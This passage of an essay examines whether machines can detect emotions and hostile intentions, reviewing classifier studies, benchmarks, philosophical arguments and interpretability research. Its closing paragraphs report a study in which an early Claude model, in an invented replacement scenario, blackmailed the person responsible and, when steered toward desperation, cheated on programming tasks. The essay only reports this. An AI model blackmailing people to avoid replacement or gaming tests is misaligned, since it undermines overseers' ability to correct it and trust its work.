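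*Smartphone monitoring of smiling as a behavioral proxy of well-being* (2025) has a similar gap. It uses a network that classifies people as smiling or not with 90.8% accuracy. Human raters supplied the correct answers by looking at the pictures, so a polite smile counts the same as a happy one.

FriendBench tested whether multimodal models could identify a fact behind people's behaviour, in this case whether two people had met before. Few of the models did reliably better than guessing. Nobody in the clips was trying to deceive the viewer, so the test does not measure how well the models detect pretence. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that general models can match the specialised systems.

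### When few people are faking

The Buffalo press release mentions security, job screening, medicine and law as possible uses for the pain detector. How useful it would be depends on how many people are faking. Suppose 1,000 people say they are in pain, 100 of them are faking, and the system is right about 85% of both the fakers and the honest people. It would flag 85 fakers and 135 of the 900 honest people, so only 39% of the 220 people flagged would be faking.

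In general, if *a* is the accuracy on both groups and *b* is the proportion of people who are faking, the proportion of flagged people who are faking is

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

When half the people are faking, 85% of those flagged are faking. When one person in 100 is faking, only about 5% of those flagged are. In the example, only 15 of the 780 unflagged people are faking, so the system would be more reliable for clearing people than for catching them.

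An insurer might propose testing the flagged people again, but the system's mistakes are unlikely to be random. If they were, about 72 of the 85 fakers and about 20 of the 135 honest people would fail again, so 78% of those who failed twice would be faking. But Katja Wiech, the pain researcher who wrote the IASP commentary, worries about people who express real pain in an unusual way. Someone like that might fail every time, and each failure would look like further evidence of lying.

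Hasan and colleagues raise a similar concern about people with Down syndrome or a cleft lip, whose smiles may not fit the patterns that the measurements assume. Errors in reading faces can also vary with race. Khan and Stinson looked at faces to which two emotion-recognition models had assigned a negative emotion such as anger or sadness. Among these faces, 23.4% of the people annotators had labelled white were smiling, compared with 33% of those labelled Black and 37.7% of those labelled Southeast Asian. The models were naming emotions, not detecting faked ones, but the result shows that a single accuracy figure can hide which groups are misread more often.

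### What the labels record

Even a perfect score would show only that a system could reproduce the labels. According to Khan and Stinson, researchers have usually obtained "spontaneous" expressions by showing people film clips or photographs. They obtain posed expressions by asking for them. Neither procedure records what the person felt. Someone who finds the film dull may smile because the camera is running, and someone told to smile may be amused at having to do it.

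Acting happy in everyday life also differs from posing for a researcher. A guest who acts happy wants the host to believe it, has probably practised since childhood, and can adjust the act if the host looks doubtful. A volunteer who smiles on request has no one to deceive. Wittgenstein's remark about the dog seems to apply, because the surroundings that would make the smile a pretence are missing. The students in the earlier ice-water experiment were at least trying to convince someone, though they had little to lose if they failed.

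A smile classifier's accuracy at a dinner party is therefore hard to predict. Some guests may reproduce the cues of a felt smile, as the skilled actor did in the two-cue example. Others may have smiled politely so often that the movement has become as smooth as a felt smile. A classifier trained on volunteers' posed smiles might label all of these guests happy.

Real events provide better examples of acted emotion, but not necessarily better labels. *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* describes research on people who pleaded for the return of missing children, some of whom were lying. The muscles associated with grief contracted more often in the honest pleaders, and the liars more often showed traces of a smile. The liars had every reason to act well, but the label recorded whether people were lying, not whether they were grieving. A parent who has killed a child may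 also feel grief, and a system that correctly detected it would be marked wrong.

A better test would use people who have a reason to act, and would find out what they feel without relying on their faces. Researchers could ask volunteers to rate a set of presents in private, and later have a friend give each volunteer one they had rated either high or low. All the volunteers would want to please the friend, so even those who liked their present would probably be smiling partly on purpose. A system that only detected deliberate smiles could not tell the two groups apart. The private ratings would be an imperfect record of feeling, since a volunteer might love a low-rated present because of who gave it, but they would come much closer to showing whether a volunteer was happy.

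## Can machines tell hostile from friendly intentions?

Intentions can be easier to check than feelings. An experimenter can tell one person to chase another and test whether observers recognise the chase from a recording. But a visitor who means harm has reason to look harmless, so hostile intentions may be hard to detect in the cases that matter most.

### How little people need

Viewers of a 1944 film of moving shapes by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel saw a social scene with pursuit, conflict, fear and escape, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). *fog* (2026) describes the plot as a bigger triangle bullying two smaller shapes. The film shows how readily people see hostility in movement, but it can't show how accurately they do so, because the shapes have no intentions to be right or wrong about.

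In *Accurate judgments of intention from motion cues alone*, Barrett, Todd and colleagues (2005) measured accuracy by recording people whose intentions the researchers had assigned. Two players in separate rooms each used a mouse to steer an arrowhead around an otherwise empty screen, acting out one of six interactions: chasing, fighting, courting, following, guarding or playing. A third person watched the arrowheads and guessed the interaction, and all three earned about 50 US cents for each correct guess.

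Twelve other German adults then watched 40-second clips of the arrowheads. They chose the right interaction 75% of the time, when guessing would have scored 17%. They did best on chasing (88%) and courting (85%) and never confused the two, although both involve one party approaching another. The comparison closest to hostile versus friendly was fighting versus playing. In 48 judgements of each, the adults mistook fighting for play six times and play for fighting six times.

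The skill does not seem to depend on growing up with cartoons and computer games. In an easier version with two options for each clip, Shuar adults from the Ecuadorian Amazon, most of whom had hardly used a computer, scored 79%, and German adults scored 80%. German four-year-olds scored 64%, still better than guessing.

People would probably score below 75% on ordinary movement. The players earned money by being understood, so their movements were signals and not merely cues. The researchers also kept only the four clips of each interaction that earlier judges had found easiest. In a 1999 study by three of the same researchers, the players followed instructions on how to move and were not paid for being understood, and observers scored only 49%.

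A short program could measure some of the cues. In the recordings, a chasing arrowhead moved at an average of 740 pixels a second and a following one at 137, so a rule that classified anything above 400 pixels a second as chasing would separate most chases from most cases of following. People confused those two interactions in eight of 96 judgements. But the rule would also classify many courting arrowheads as chasers, because they averaged 612 pixels a second. To tell courting from chasing, a program would need further cues, such as the speed of the other arrowhead, which averaged 722 pixels a second when chased and 239 when courted.

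Engineers were building machines to sort intentions long before machines could analyse video of people well. In the early 1970s, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby wrote PARRY, a program that imitated a man with paranoia in typed interviews. PARRY sorted the interviewer's remarks by how malevolent they appeared, and malevolent remarks raised the numbers that represented its fear, anger and mistrust. Colby designed it to find malice where there was none, not to judge intentions accurately. Kismet, the robot with the childlike face, used the pitch and energy of people's voices, but not their words, to sort speech into approval, prohibition, calls for attention, comfort and neutral speech. Both machines responded differently to friendly and unfriendly treatment, which makes them early examples of social discrimination.

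### Working out who is helping whom

Speed and distance are often not enough to tell helping from hindering. Two people carrying a sofa and two people fighting over one may move at the same speed and stay the same distance apart, so an observer has to work out what each person is trying to do.

In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this with animations in the style of Heider and Simmel's film. A program gave two shapes goals, such as moving a ball to a corner or keeping the other shape away from it, and simulated what they did. The relationship between the shapes was friendly, neutral or adversarial. Since the program had set the goals, there was a correct answer. Twenty people judged each of 100 animations, and on average they identified the relationship 89% of the time and the goals 78%.

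The researchers also built a model, SIMPLE, that works backwards from movements to goals. It starts with guesses about what each shape wants, how strong it is and whether it means to help or hinder the other. It then simulates what would happen if each guess were true and compares the result with the animation. Where the two differ most, it revises the guess and tries again. The formula for how well a guess *h* fits the observed movement *s* is

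*P*(*s* | *h*) = e^(−*βD*),

where *D* is the total distance between the simulated and observed positions, and *β* sets how severely the model penalises a mismatch. Suppose *β* is 1, and the simulation of two friends carrying a ball misses the observed path by 3 units, while the simulation of two rivals misses it by 1. The fits are e^(−3), or about 0.05, and e^(−1), or about 0.37. If both guesses were equally likely at the start, the model gives the rivals a probability of 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.05), or about 88%.

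SIMPLE's accuracy in identifying relationships did not differ significantly from people's in any type of scene. SocialGNN is a neural network that learned from labelled animations without simulating anything. It never identified the relationship correctly when two shapes were trying to take the same ball to different places. Both shapes were stuck to the ball and moved with it, which looks like cooperation to a system that relies on movement. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general multimodal model, was also less accurate than people.

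It doesn't follow that a machine needs to simulate goals to tell friends from enemies. SIMPLE was given the physics of this small world, where there were only a few possible goals, while a real situation such as a dinner party has no short list of goals. But SocialGNN's mistake shows how a system can do well on many scenes by using a cue that is misleading in others.

Newer models have trouble with a subtler version of the task. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 12 short animations of triangles to nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In four animations one triangle persuades, mocks or deceives another, in four one chases or follows another, and in four the triangles drift about. The models described each animation in their own words, and three other AI models scored each description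 from 0 to 5 for how much intention it attributed to the triangles.

The nine models averaged 2.3 on the animations of persuading, mocking and deceiving. In an earlier study, typical adults averaged 4.3 and autistic adults 2.9. All nine models scored below the typical adults. The models' descriptions of chasing and following were much closer to those of typical adults. This may be because a chase is visible in the positions of the triangles, whereas mockery depends on timing.

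The models could see little of the timing because they received each 20-second animation as 16 stills on a single sheet, about one every 1.25 seconds. People had scored the human descriptions, whereas AI models scored the models' descriptions, and Zhang and colleagues did not check how closely human and AI scorers agree. The result is recent evidence of a weakness in the models, but presenting the animations as stills may explain part of it.

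### Rating people in films

Models do much better with pictures of real people. The most thorough comparison is *GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels* (Santavirta, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Despite the title, its main results come from GPT-4.1, a later model that OpenAI released in April 2025.

The researchers used 234 clips, mostly from Hollywood films and about ten seconds long on average, and took two still images from each. More than 2,000 people rated how strongly social features were present, with ten people rating each feature in each image or clip. The final analysis covered 136 features, including crying, dominance, flirting-related states such as sexual arousal, and physical aggression. GPT-4.1 rated the same material five times, and the researchers averaged its ratings.

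They measured agreement as the correlation between the model's ratings and people's average rating, which is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in step and 0 if there is no such relation. To judge the model's score, they calculated the same correlation between one person and the average of the others, and between two groups of five people.

| | GPT-4.1 and the human average | One person and the others' average | Two groups of five people |
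|---|---|---|---|
| Still images | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Film clips | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

The model's ratings were closer to the general view than a typical individual's on 95% of the features in images and 85% of those in clips. It did about as well as a group of five people on images, but the group did better on clips by a statistically significant margin.

Comparing the model with one person somewhat favors the model, because its ratings were averaged over five runs while the person rated each item once. Averaging removes many small errors, such as dragging a slider a little too far. A group of five people is a fairer standard, although five runs of one model are more alike than five people are.

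GPT-4.1 was weak on some of the features most relevant to hostility. Its agreement on clips was 0.93 for crying but only 0.27 for ignoring someone. It also did considerably worse than a single person on physical aggression, hitting or hurting someone, yelling and whispering. This is probably because it received eight frames from each clip and a written transcript of the speech. A slap can easily fall between two frames, and a transcript does not record how loudly someone spoke. Ignoring someone may be hard to detect in a few separate pictures because it consists mainly of not responding.

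These gaps may therefore come as much from the input as from the model. Newer models can process video and sound directly, so the figures for yelling and aggression are probably out of date. The overall agreement of 0.74 is still good evidence of what a model could do in 2025, and there is no obvious reason for later models to do worse.

Santavirta and colleagues scanned the brains of 97 people while they watched film clips, and mapped which areas became more active when a given social feature was present. They made the maps once with human ratings of the clips and once with GPT-4.1's ratings. They then counted how many features each area responded to, and the two resulting maps correlated at 0.95. This shows that researchers could use the model's ratings in place of people's for this kind of work. Because both sets of maps are of human brains, the result is not evidence that anything inside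 the model resembles a brain.

Tests of real conversations have been less favourable, at least for older models. In *HumanSense*, Qin, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked models whether the people in a video were getting on well or in conflict. On 30 such questions, people scored 96.7%, GPT-4o scored 46.7%, and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a far smaller model, scored 76.7%. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B received the audio, but GPT-4o did not because its programming interface did not accept audio at the time. GPT-4o's score is therefore for a 2024 model working without sound, and does not show how well current models perform.

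### Reading too much into a gesture

A system meant to detect hostility must also recognise when hostility is absent. A guest who crosses her arms may be annoyed with the host, or she may feel cold.

Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Motions*, tested this with four-second clips from films, sitcoms and reality shows, each containing a gesture whose meaning the model had to choose from four options. Human annotators had judged that some gestures were noticeable but revealed nothing about the person's state of mind. OpenAI's o1 chose correctly for 64.9% of the meaningful gestures, about the same as people without training in psychology (63.3%). For the meaningless ones it scored 50.6%, compared with 73.3% for the untrained people and 86.3% for psychologists. Some smaller models did far worse, and one of them assigned a meaning to every meaningless gesture.

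Newer models may have improved, since o1 dates from 2024. But o1 and the others read too much into gestures, while the nine models of 2026 read too little into the movements of triangles. This may be because people have written a great deal about what crossed arms mean and very little about what it means when a triangle bobs up and down. In the gesture study, large models without any video did better than the psychologists at matching gestures to the meanings in a body-language dictionary. A model that has learned such associations from text may apply them whether or not they fit the situation.

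### A few dots of light

Films contain many clues besides movement, including weapons, costumes and dialogue. Point-light displays remove nearly all of these by showing only moving dots at the main joints of the body, yet people still see someone dancing or two people shaking hands. In *Emotions and intentions are understood from biological motion across remote cultures*, Kreung participants recognised anger, fear, happiness, sadness and pride in Western point-light displays more often than expected by chance, but not love.

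*Evaluating Point-Light Biological Motion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 70 displays of two people interacting. Two human raters were right more than 90% of the time, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged about 50%.

That average combines two kinds of test. When Gemini chose from three options, where guessing would score 33%, it identified the action correctly 41% of the time and the intention 48% of the time. When it described the display in its own words, its answers matched the correct label 54% of the time for action and 56% for intention. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded those descriptions, so the multiple-choice figures are safer to rely on.

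Averaged over all six models, accuracy was 75% for holding hands, 17% for quarrelling and 8% for violence. The models often failed to recognise conflict, but there are too few clips to conclude that they could recognise only friendliness. The figures for quarrelling and violence seem to come from a single clip each, and the models also did badly on comforting, which is a friendly act.

The models also received much less information than a person watching the display. They were given eight consecutive frames, each 128 pixels square, which at 30 frames a second covers about a quarter of a second of movement. That is very little motion for a test meant to isolate motion, and I expect most people would do worse under the same conditions.

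More frames might not have solved the problem. Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* that shuffling a video's frames made little difference to how well models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised emotions. Order may matter less for emotions than for intentions. If one man's arm is extended and another man is on the ground, the order of events shows whether the first pushed the second or is helping him up, so a model that ignores the order cannot tell which happened.

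In *The Social Gaze of LLMs*, Liu, Rabbani and colleagues (2025) reviewed 176 studies of systems that use language models to interpret human behaviour. Most of the systems first turned pictures and sound into text, which removes much of the timing and tone. The point-light scores come from 2025 models, and later models may do better. But Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the models they tested had trouble with triangles, which suggests that reading intentions from sparse movement was still not easy for those models.

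### Friends or strangers

FriendBench tested whether judges could tell if two people had met, and some of the models it tested were given real video with sound. The best of these models scored 66.7%, compared with 71.9% for the human majority, and answered "stranger" far too often.

Signal detection theory separates how well a judge can tell two groups apart from how much the judge favours one answer. Let *H* be the proportion of acquainted pairs that the judge calls acquainted, and *F* the proportion of strangers that the judge calls acquainted. The measure of discrimination is

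*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For the best model, *H* was 0.417 and *F* was 0.083, so *d*′ is −0.21 − (−1.38), or about 1.17. For the human majority, *H* was 0.702 and *F* was 0.255, which gives about 1.19. With a small correction for extreme proportions, Girard and colleagues report 1.12 and 1.16.

A judge with a *d*′ of 1.12 who favoured neither answer would be right about 71% of the time on this test. The model could therefore have nearly matched the human majority by answering "acquainted" more often. Engineers who knew how many pairs were acquainted could make that adjustment without improving the model's perception.

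The best model was Gemini 3.5 Flash with step-by-step reasoning turned off. With reasoning turned on, it scored 58.3%, and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57.3%, though with only 96 pairs these differences could be due to chance. Only five of the 26 systems judged video, all of them versions of Google's Gemini or Meta's Muse Spark. Claude Opus 4.8 got only transcripts, on which the human raters did no better than guessing either. The results date from July 2026 and are among the most recent available, but they don't show how well Claude or GPT models would judge video.

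Two people who know each other may still loathe each other. FriendBench tests whether a model can infer a social fact from manner alone, which is only part of what a host needs to judge a visitor.

### How the answer is read

A model's score also depends on how researchers ask the question and turn the reply into a number. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, October 2026) shows how large this effect can be. It re-examines a test in which four psychology experts had rated 2,500 portraits for 40 emotions, from 0 (absent) to 7. The original researchers had concluded that models were on average hardly better than guessing.

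One of the original instructions required models to list exactly 25 emotions for every face, so a model that detected three had to add 22 more. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.001 with this instruction and 0.432 with another that included examples and set no fixed number. The scores measure agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what guessing would achieve. The measure weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point difference counts 16 times as much as a one-point difference.

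Hallmen and colleagues then tested 11 models whose internal calculations they could inspect. They asked about one emotion at a time ("Does this face express elation?") instead of asking for a list, and recorded the probability the model gave to the answer "yes". In one case, the model's written list left out elation, which three of the four experts had seen in the face. The model's probability of "yes" was only about 1%, but this was higher than for 84% of the other portraits. The probabilities therefore ranked this face as fairly elated, which the list did not show.

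On the five emotions that experts agreed about most, agreement between two experts was 0.468. The same models averaged 0.425, below expert agreement, when the researchers used the models' written lists, and 0.553, above it, when they used the probabilities. About half the improvement came from asking about one emotion at a time and half from using the probability.

The higher figure depends on how the researchers converted the models' probabilities to the experts' scale of 0 to 7. A probability of 1% has no obvious place on that scale, so they ranked each model's probabilities and matched the ranks to the spread of the experts' ratings. Without that step, the models averaged 0.415, below expert agreement. The step is reasonable for finding out what information a model has, but it can't be done without expert ratings, which someone using the model may not have. The models also did not match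 a panel of experts. The average of three experts agreed with the fourth at 0.563, and only one model did significantly better than that.

Careless questions may not explain every poor result for machines. When Hallmen and colleagues used photographs of real people posing one of six expressions, reading probabilities raised accuracy by only three percentage points on average, and slightly lowered it when they left out neutral faces. The point-light test asked for one choice from three, which is more like the photographs than like a list of 25 emotions, so a better way of reading the answers might not have helped much there. There is more reason to doubt low scores on open-ended ratings.

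### Agreeing with observers and being right

An image generator made the 2,500 portraits, so they show no real person's feelings. The models and the experts could agree about whether a face looked elated, but there was no actual elation for them to detect. The film ratings are similar because they measure how a scene strikes people, and an actor who plays a murderer need not be hostile to anyone.

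A system that agrees with observers is useful for some purposes, such as searching a film archive for scenes viewers would call threatening. But someone deciding whether to open the door needs to know what the visitor intends, and high agreement with observers is only indirect evidence that a machine can tell.

Agreement with human observers is an indirect measure of how accurately a machine judges intentions. Suppose observers class 100 visitors as hostile or friendly, the majority is right about 80 of them, and a machine gives the same answer as the majority for 90. The machine is right about 70 visitors if the majority was right in all ten cases where they differ, and about 90 if the majority was wrong in all ten. The same agreement score could therefore come from a machine that is clearly worse than people or one that is clearly better.

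The results of Qin and colleagues suggest that the difference matters in practice. People scored 96.7% when judging whether a conversation was harmonious, but only 53.3% when judging whether a speaker was lying. The correct answers about harmony came from an AI model's ratings of how the conversation appeared, which people checked, while those about lying concerned something the speakers were trying to hide. Each figure rests on only 30 questions, but the gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance. On the full set of questions about lying, the best model scored 56.5%.

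The experiments with arrowheads and animations do have correct answers about intentions, because the researchers assigned them. But the players were trying to make their intentions obvious, and the animated shapes could not disguise theirs. A burglar who poses as a meter reader is hiding his intentions. There is fairly good evidence that machines can recognise displayed hostility, especially in films, but very little evidence that they can detect concealed hostility.

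Observers can also share a prejudice. If most of them see hostility in one group's neutral faces, a machine that judged those faces correctly would score lower, just as a network would if it correctly judged an actor who had fooled all the observers.

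## Does equal accuracy show the same kind of perception?

A machine that shared people's judgements of strangers, prejudices included, would give the same answers as people but might reach them quite differently. The levels at which we can compare the two form a rough ladder:

- **same answers:** it gives each face, voice or scene the label that people give
- **same errors:** it goes wrong on the same cases and in the same direction
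- **same cues:** its answers depend on the same features of what it sees and hears
- **same internal organisation:** its inner states relate to each other, and to its inputs and outputs, as people's do
- **same use in action:** it does the same things with what it picks up, such as comforting someone or leaving the room

The order is only rough. A dog that backs away from a shouting man responds to his anger much as a person might, although it can't answer questions about him.

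The main views disagree about what a system must share with people to have the same kind of perception. A behaviourist can accept matching answers as enough, as long as these include everything the system would do in other circumstances, including how it uses what it perceives. Functionalists require both internal organisation and use to match, because a state's causal role consists of both. Churchland does too, and also expects the organisation to resemble the brain's trained connections. Simulation theorists require a particular organisation, in which the states that make a system afraid also help it to recognise fear in others. For interaction theorists and followers of Wittgenstein, how the system uses its perception in action matters most. Searle would accept none of these as enough, because he thinks a program could match people on all of them and still lack the causal powers of a brain.

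On all of these views, errors and cues matter mainly as evidence of how a system is organised, which is harder to observe. None of the views requires systems to make the same errors or use the same cues as an end in itself.

### A machine that looks up every answer

Ned Block's imaginary machine is the standard argument for examining how a system produces its answers as well as the answers themselves. Suppose programmers have stored every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour. Each time someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and prints the next line. Its replies are as sensible as a person's, but it produces them only by searching a list.

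In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block uses the machine to defend what he calls psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation even though only one of them is intelligent.

The argument works for faces too. Suppose a list records what a particular person would say about every possible picture of 4,096 points, the size EMPATH used, with 256 shades of grey for each point. A machine that looks up each picture and prints the listed answer will match that person's answers and errors exactly. It will even pass tests of cues. If an experimenter lowers the eyebrows in a picture, the machine's answer will change just as the person's would, because the altered picture is also on the list. No experiment that only varies the pictures and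 records the answers could tell the machine from the person.

Nobody could build this machine, because there are 256^4096 possible pictures, or about 10^9864, and only about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. That doesn't affect Block's conclusion, which is about what intelligence is. But a real system that labels thousands of unfamiliar faces correctly cannot have them all on a list, so it must be using regularities in the faces. A model could still memorise on a smaller scale if its training data included the questions in a published test.

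Functionalists can accept Block's argument against defining mental states by behaviour alone. *Troubles with Functionalism* describes the simplest version of their theory, in which a table lists what a system does and which state it enters next for each combination of input and current state. A mental state is whatever occupies the right place in the table. Suppose a household robot can be relaxed or wary. If a visitor frowns while the robot is relaxed, it asks what the visitor wants and becomes wary. If the visitor frowns again, it calls its owner, but if the visitor smiles, it relaxes. On this theory, the robot's wariness is the state with those connections to what the visitor does, what the robot does and which state comes next.

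A list of complete encounters could produce the same behaviour, but it would have a separate entry for each encounter and no single state that functioned as wariness in all of them. The functionalist can therefore say that the list lacks the capacity because it is organised in the wrong way.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues, against Block, that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour and not in its inner processes. This seems reasonable for a machine that only prints labels, since people who see fear do much more than name it. But Block could add actions to the machine's list of responses, and a defender of behaviourism would then have to find a fault in the behaviour that a longer list could not correct.

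### Comparing answers and errors

The computer system that detects faked pain is useful because it judges pain differently from people. It fails to match them on the first rung because it is much more accurate, at 85% compared with their 51%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the system and a person would give the same answer for 0.85 × 0.51 + 0.15 × 0.49 of the clips, or about 51%, which is barely above the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

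A person and a machine can be equally accurate and still disagree often. Suppose each judges 100 visitors and gets 80 right. They agree about everyone if they make the same 20 mistakes, but about only 60 visitors if none of their mistakes overlap. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree about roughly 68 visitors, so only agreement above that level suggests that they find the same visitors difficult.

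In FriendBench, people and models tended to have trouble with the same clips, despite the best model's bias towards "stranger". Girard and colleagues compared the human panel's accuracy on each clip with the combined accuracy of all the models. They analysed acquainted pairs and strangers separately so that the models' preference for one answer would not hide the pattern. The correlations were 0.58 for sound alone and 0.44 for video with sound. So something in the clips makes them hard for both people and machines, though possibly for different reasons.

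The film study that tested GPT-4.1 also had mixed results. The model agreed less with people on features that people disagreed about among themselves. But it gave lower ratings than people did when a feature was only faintly present. Santavirta and colleagues suggest that people may be better at noticing such slight signs.

They also compared how the 136 social features relate to one another in the model's ratings and in people's. For each of the 9,180 pairs of features, they compared whether scenes that score high on one also score high on the other, as presumably happens with crying and sadness. The pattern of these relationships in the model's ratings correlated with the pattern in people's at 0.89 for images and 0.87 for film clips. The main dimensions also matched, including how pleasant a scene was and whether people in it seemed empathetic or dominant, although the human ratings had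 some finer structure that the model's lacked.

This shows that the model's output resembles people's in ways that go well beyond getting single labels right. It is weaker evidence about perception, because the model rated all the features of a scene in one reply, whereas each person rated only six to eight. Once the model had identified someone as crying, it could have rated sadness highly because the words are associated, without finding any other sign of sadness in the picture. The study's brain scans can't settle this, because they were of people's brains.

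### Which cues people and machines use

On FriendBench, adding the picture to the sound helped people but did not raise the top model score. Different models had the top score with and without the picture, so each model's own change is more informative. With video, Gemini 3.5 Flash improved from 63.5% to 66.7%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 66.7% to 57.3% and Muse Spark from 57.3% to 54.2%. Some of these changes may be due to chance, but the results suggest that people used visual cues that these models mostly did not.

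Nobody knows which cues those were. The raters reported what they had attended to, most often rapport and responsiveness, but their reports rarely predicted how accurate they were. This fits the earlier observation that most people can't say how they recognise emotions. It also makes people harder to compare with machines, because researchers can't just ask people which cues they use and look for the same ones in a model.

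### Pigeons, autistic people and written tests

In an experiment published in 1997, Jitsumori and Yoshihara trained pigeons to distinguish happy from angry human faces, and the birds could also do this with faces they had not seen before. The researchers were testing whether pigeons do this by adding up separate features, much as the two-cue network combined the crinkling and abruptness of a smile. A pigeon that pecks correctly has no reason to expect the angry man to shout. But pigeons have eyes, a brain and presumably some capacity for fear, so the difference between their perception and ours can't simply be the difference between machines and living things.

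People can also reach the same answer in different ways. Some autistic people seem to work out expressions feature by feature, though many recognise them without difficulty. Rutherford and McIntosh tested this in 2007 with exaggerated faces. Someone who compares an exaggerated smile with a prototype should find it odd because it is far from any normal smile, while someone who follows a rule such as "raised corners of the mouth mean happiness" has less reason to object. Autistic participants were more willing than others to accept exaggerated expressions as realistic, which suggests that they relied more on rules.

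An autistic woman who recognises her friend's anger by such a rule still seems to perceive that he is angry. She may know what angered him, worry about it and apologise. Using cues differently therefore doesn't show that someone can't perceive emotions, at least when they use the answer as people usually do. Critics of machines can't rely on a difference in cues alone either. They need to show that this difference affects what the machine can do with its answer.

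Language models can do very well on written tests of emotional understanding, which don't require reading a face. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro reported in 2025 that six models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, averaged 81% on five tests of emotional intelligence, while people in the original studies of those tests averaged 56%. The questions describe a situation and ask, for example, what someone probably feels or how best to handle it. A high score shows that a model can work with descriptions of emotional situations, but not that it would notice such a situation at a dinner party, where nobody provides a description.

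Equal accuracy also doesn't show that the model would respond well. According to *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026), GPT-5 did better than other models on structured tests of emotion perception. But it ranked only eighth in English and ninth in Chinese in open conversations, which were rated by comparing pairs of models. Models that identified emotions accurately often went straight to offering solutions, which a guest who mentions a recent divorce may not want.

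### What researchers have found inside models

Unlike Block's machine, real models can be inspected. As a model processes a text or picture, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict an emotion from these activations. They can also steer the model by finding the direction in which the activations shift when an emotion is present and pushing them further that way. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain information about the emotion. If steering the model or switching off part of it changes its answers, the model probably uses that information.

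*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2025) examines how ten models infer emotions from short accounts of real events. The labels came from the writers' own reports of what they felt rather than onlookers' judgments. Using probes, the researchers found that information about the emotion built up until the middle layers and then changed little. When they copied activations from one account to another in later layers, the model usually gave the first account's emotion for the second.

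Psychologists think people's emotions depend on appraisals, such as whether something was pleasant and who caused it. Tak and colleagues also found directions for these appraisals. In one small model, strengthening the appraisal that the person had caused the event moved its answer from sadness towards guilt, as it should if the model was using something like the psychologists' theory. Tak and colleagues analysed only accounts that the models had labelled correctly, so their results are weak evidence about how the models make mistakes.

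Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) found something similar for faces and voices in *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*. They searched three multimodal models for individual units that were most active for one emotion. When they switched off the 0.5% of units in Gemma-4-12B most closely tied to each emotion in faces, recognition of that emotion fell from an average of 60.5% to 34.7%, while recognition of the others rose slightly. Switching off the same number of random units made almost no difference.

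Zhao and colleagues then switched off units that they had identified from voices and tested the model on faces. Recognition of the matching emotion fell to 42.4%. Switching off units identified from faces also impaired recognition from voices, though less strongly. We would expect these results if the model had something closer to a general concept of anger than to pattern H, the summary of face movements that does not apply to voices. But many of the units were in late layers, which may be selecting the output, so some of them may have more to do with producing the word "angry" than with perceiving anger.

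In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) took emotion directions from written stories and used them to steer how models interpreted photographs of faces. These worked about as well as directions from pictures, even though the two sets pointed in rather different ways. In Qwen3-VL, steering with directions for six emotions changed the emotion the model named for 47% of faces on average, but changed the gender it named for only 2%. Steering towards anger or fear also made the model more likely to call a face dangerous. Removing the emotion directions harmed recognition much more than removing random ones did.

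The same study compared models with each other. The direction for fear in one model had almost nothing in common with the direction for fear in another, but fear was related to the other emotions in much the same way in both. Comparing a model with a brain raises the same problem, so it is more sensible to ask whether their states have similar relationships and effects than to look for identical patterns of activity.

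Finding the part of a model that drives its answer is harder than these results might suggest. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) examines three models that process text, images and sound, and distinguishes the layers where a probe detects emotion best from those where interventions have the most effect. So even an accurate probe may not identify the layers that drive the answer.

### Reading others and guiding conduct

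Other experiments concern the emotions that a model itself expresses, rather than those it reads in other people. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found small groups of units that drive emotional expression in Llama 3.2. Adjusting these units made the model write with a chosen emotion 99.65% of the time without being asked to. An AI model judged most of these results, and the researchers checked its judgements by hand.

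The fullest study of a model's own conduct is Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). It found directions for 171 emotion words in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by having the model write stories about characters who felt each emotion. The directions varied mainly along two dimensions, which correlated with human ratings of how pleasant (r = 0.81) and how intense (r = 0.66) emotions are.

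They tested an early version of the model in an invented scenario in which it was about to be replaced and could blackmail the man responsible. It blackmailed him 22% of the time. Steering the model towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering it towards "calm" lowered it to zero. Steering towards "desperate" also made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks that it could not complete honestly, sometimes with no sign of desperation in what it wrote.

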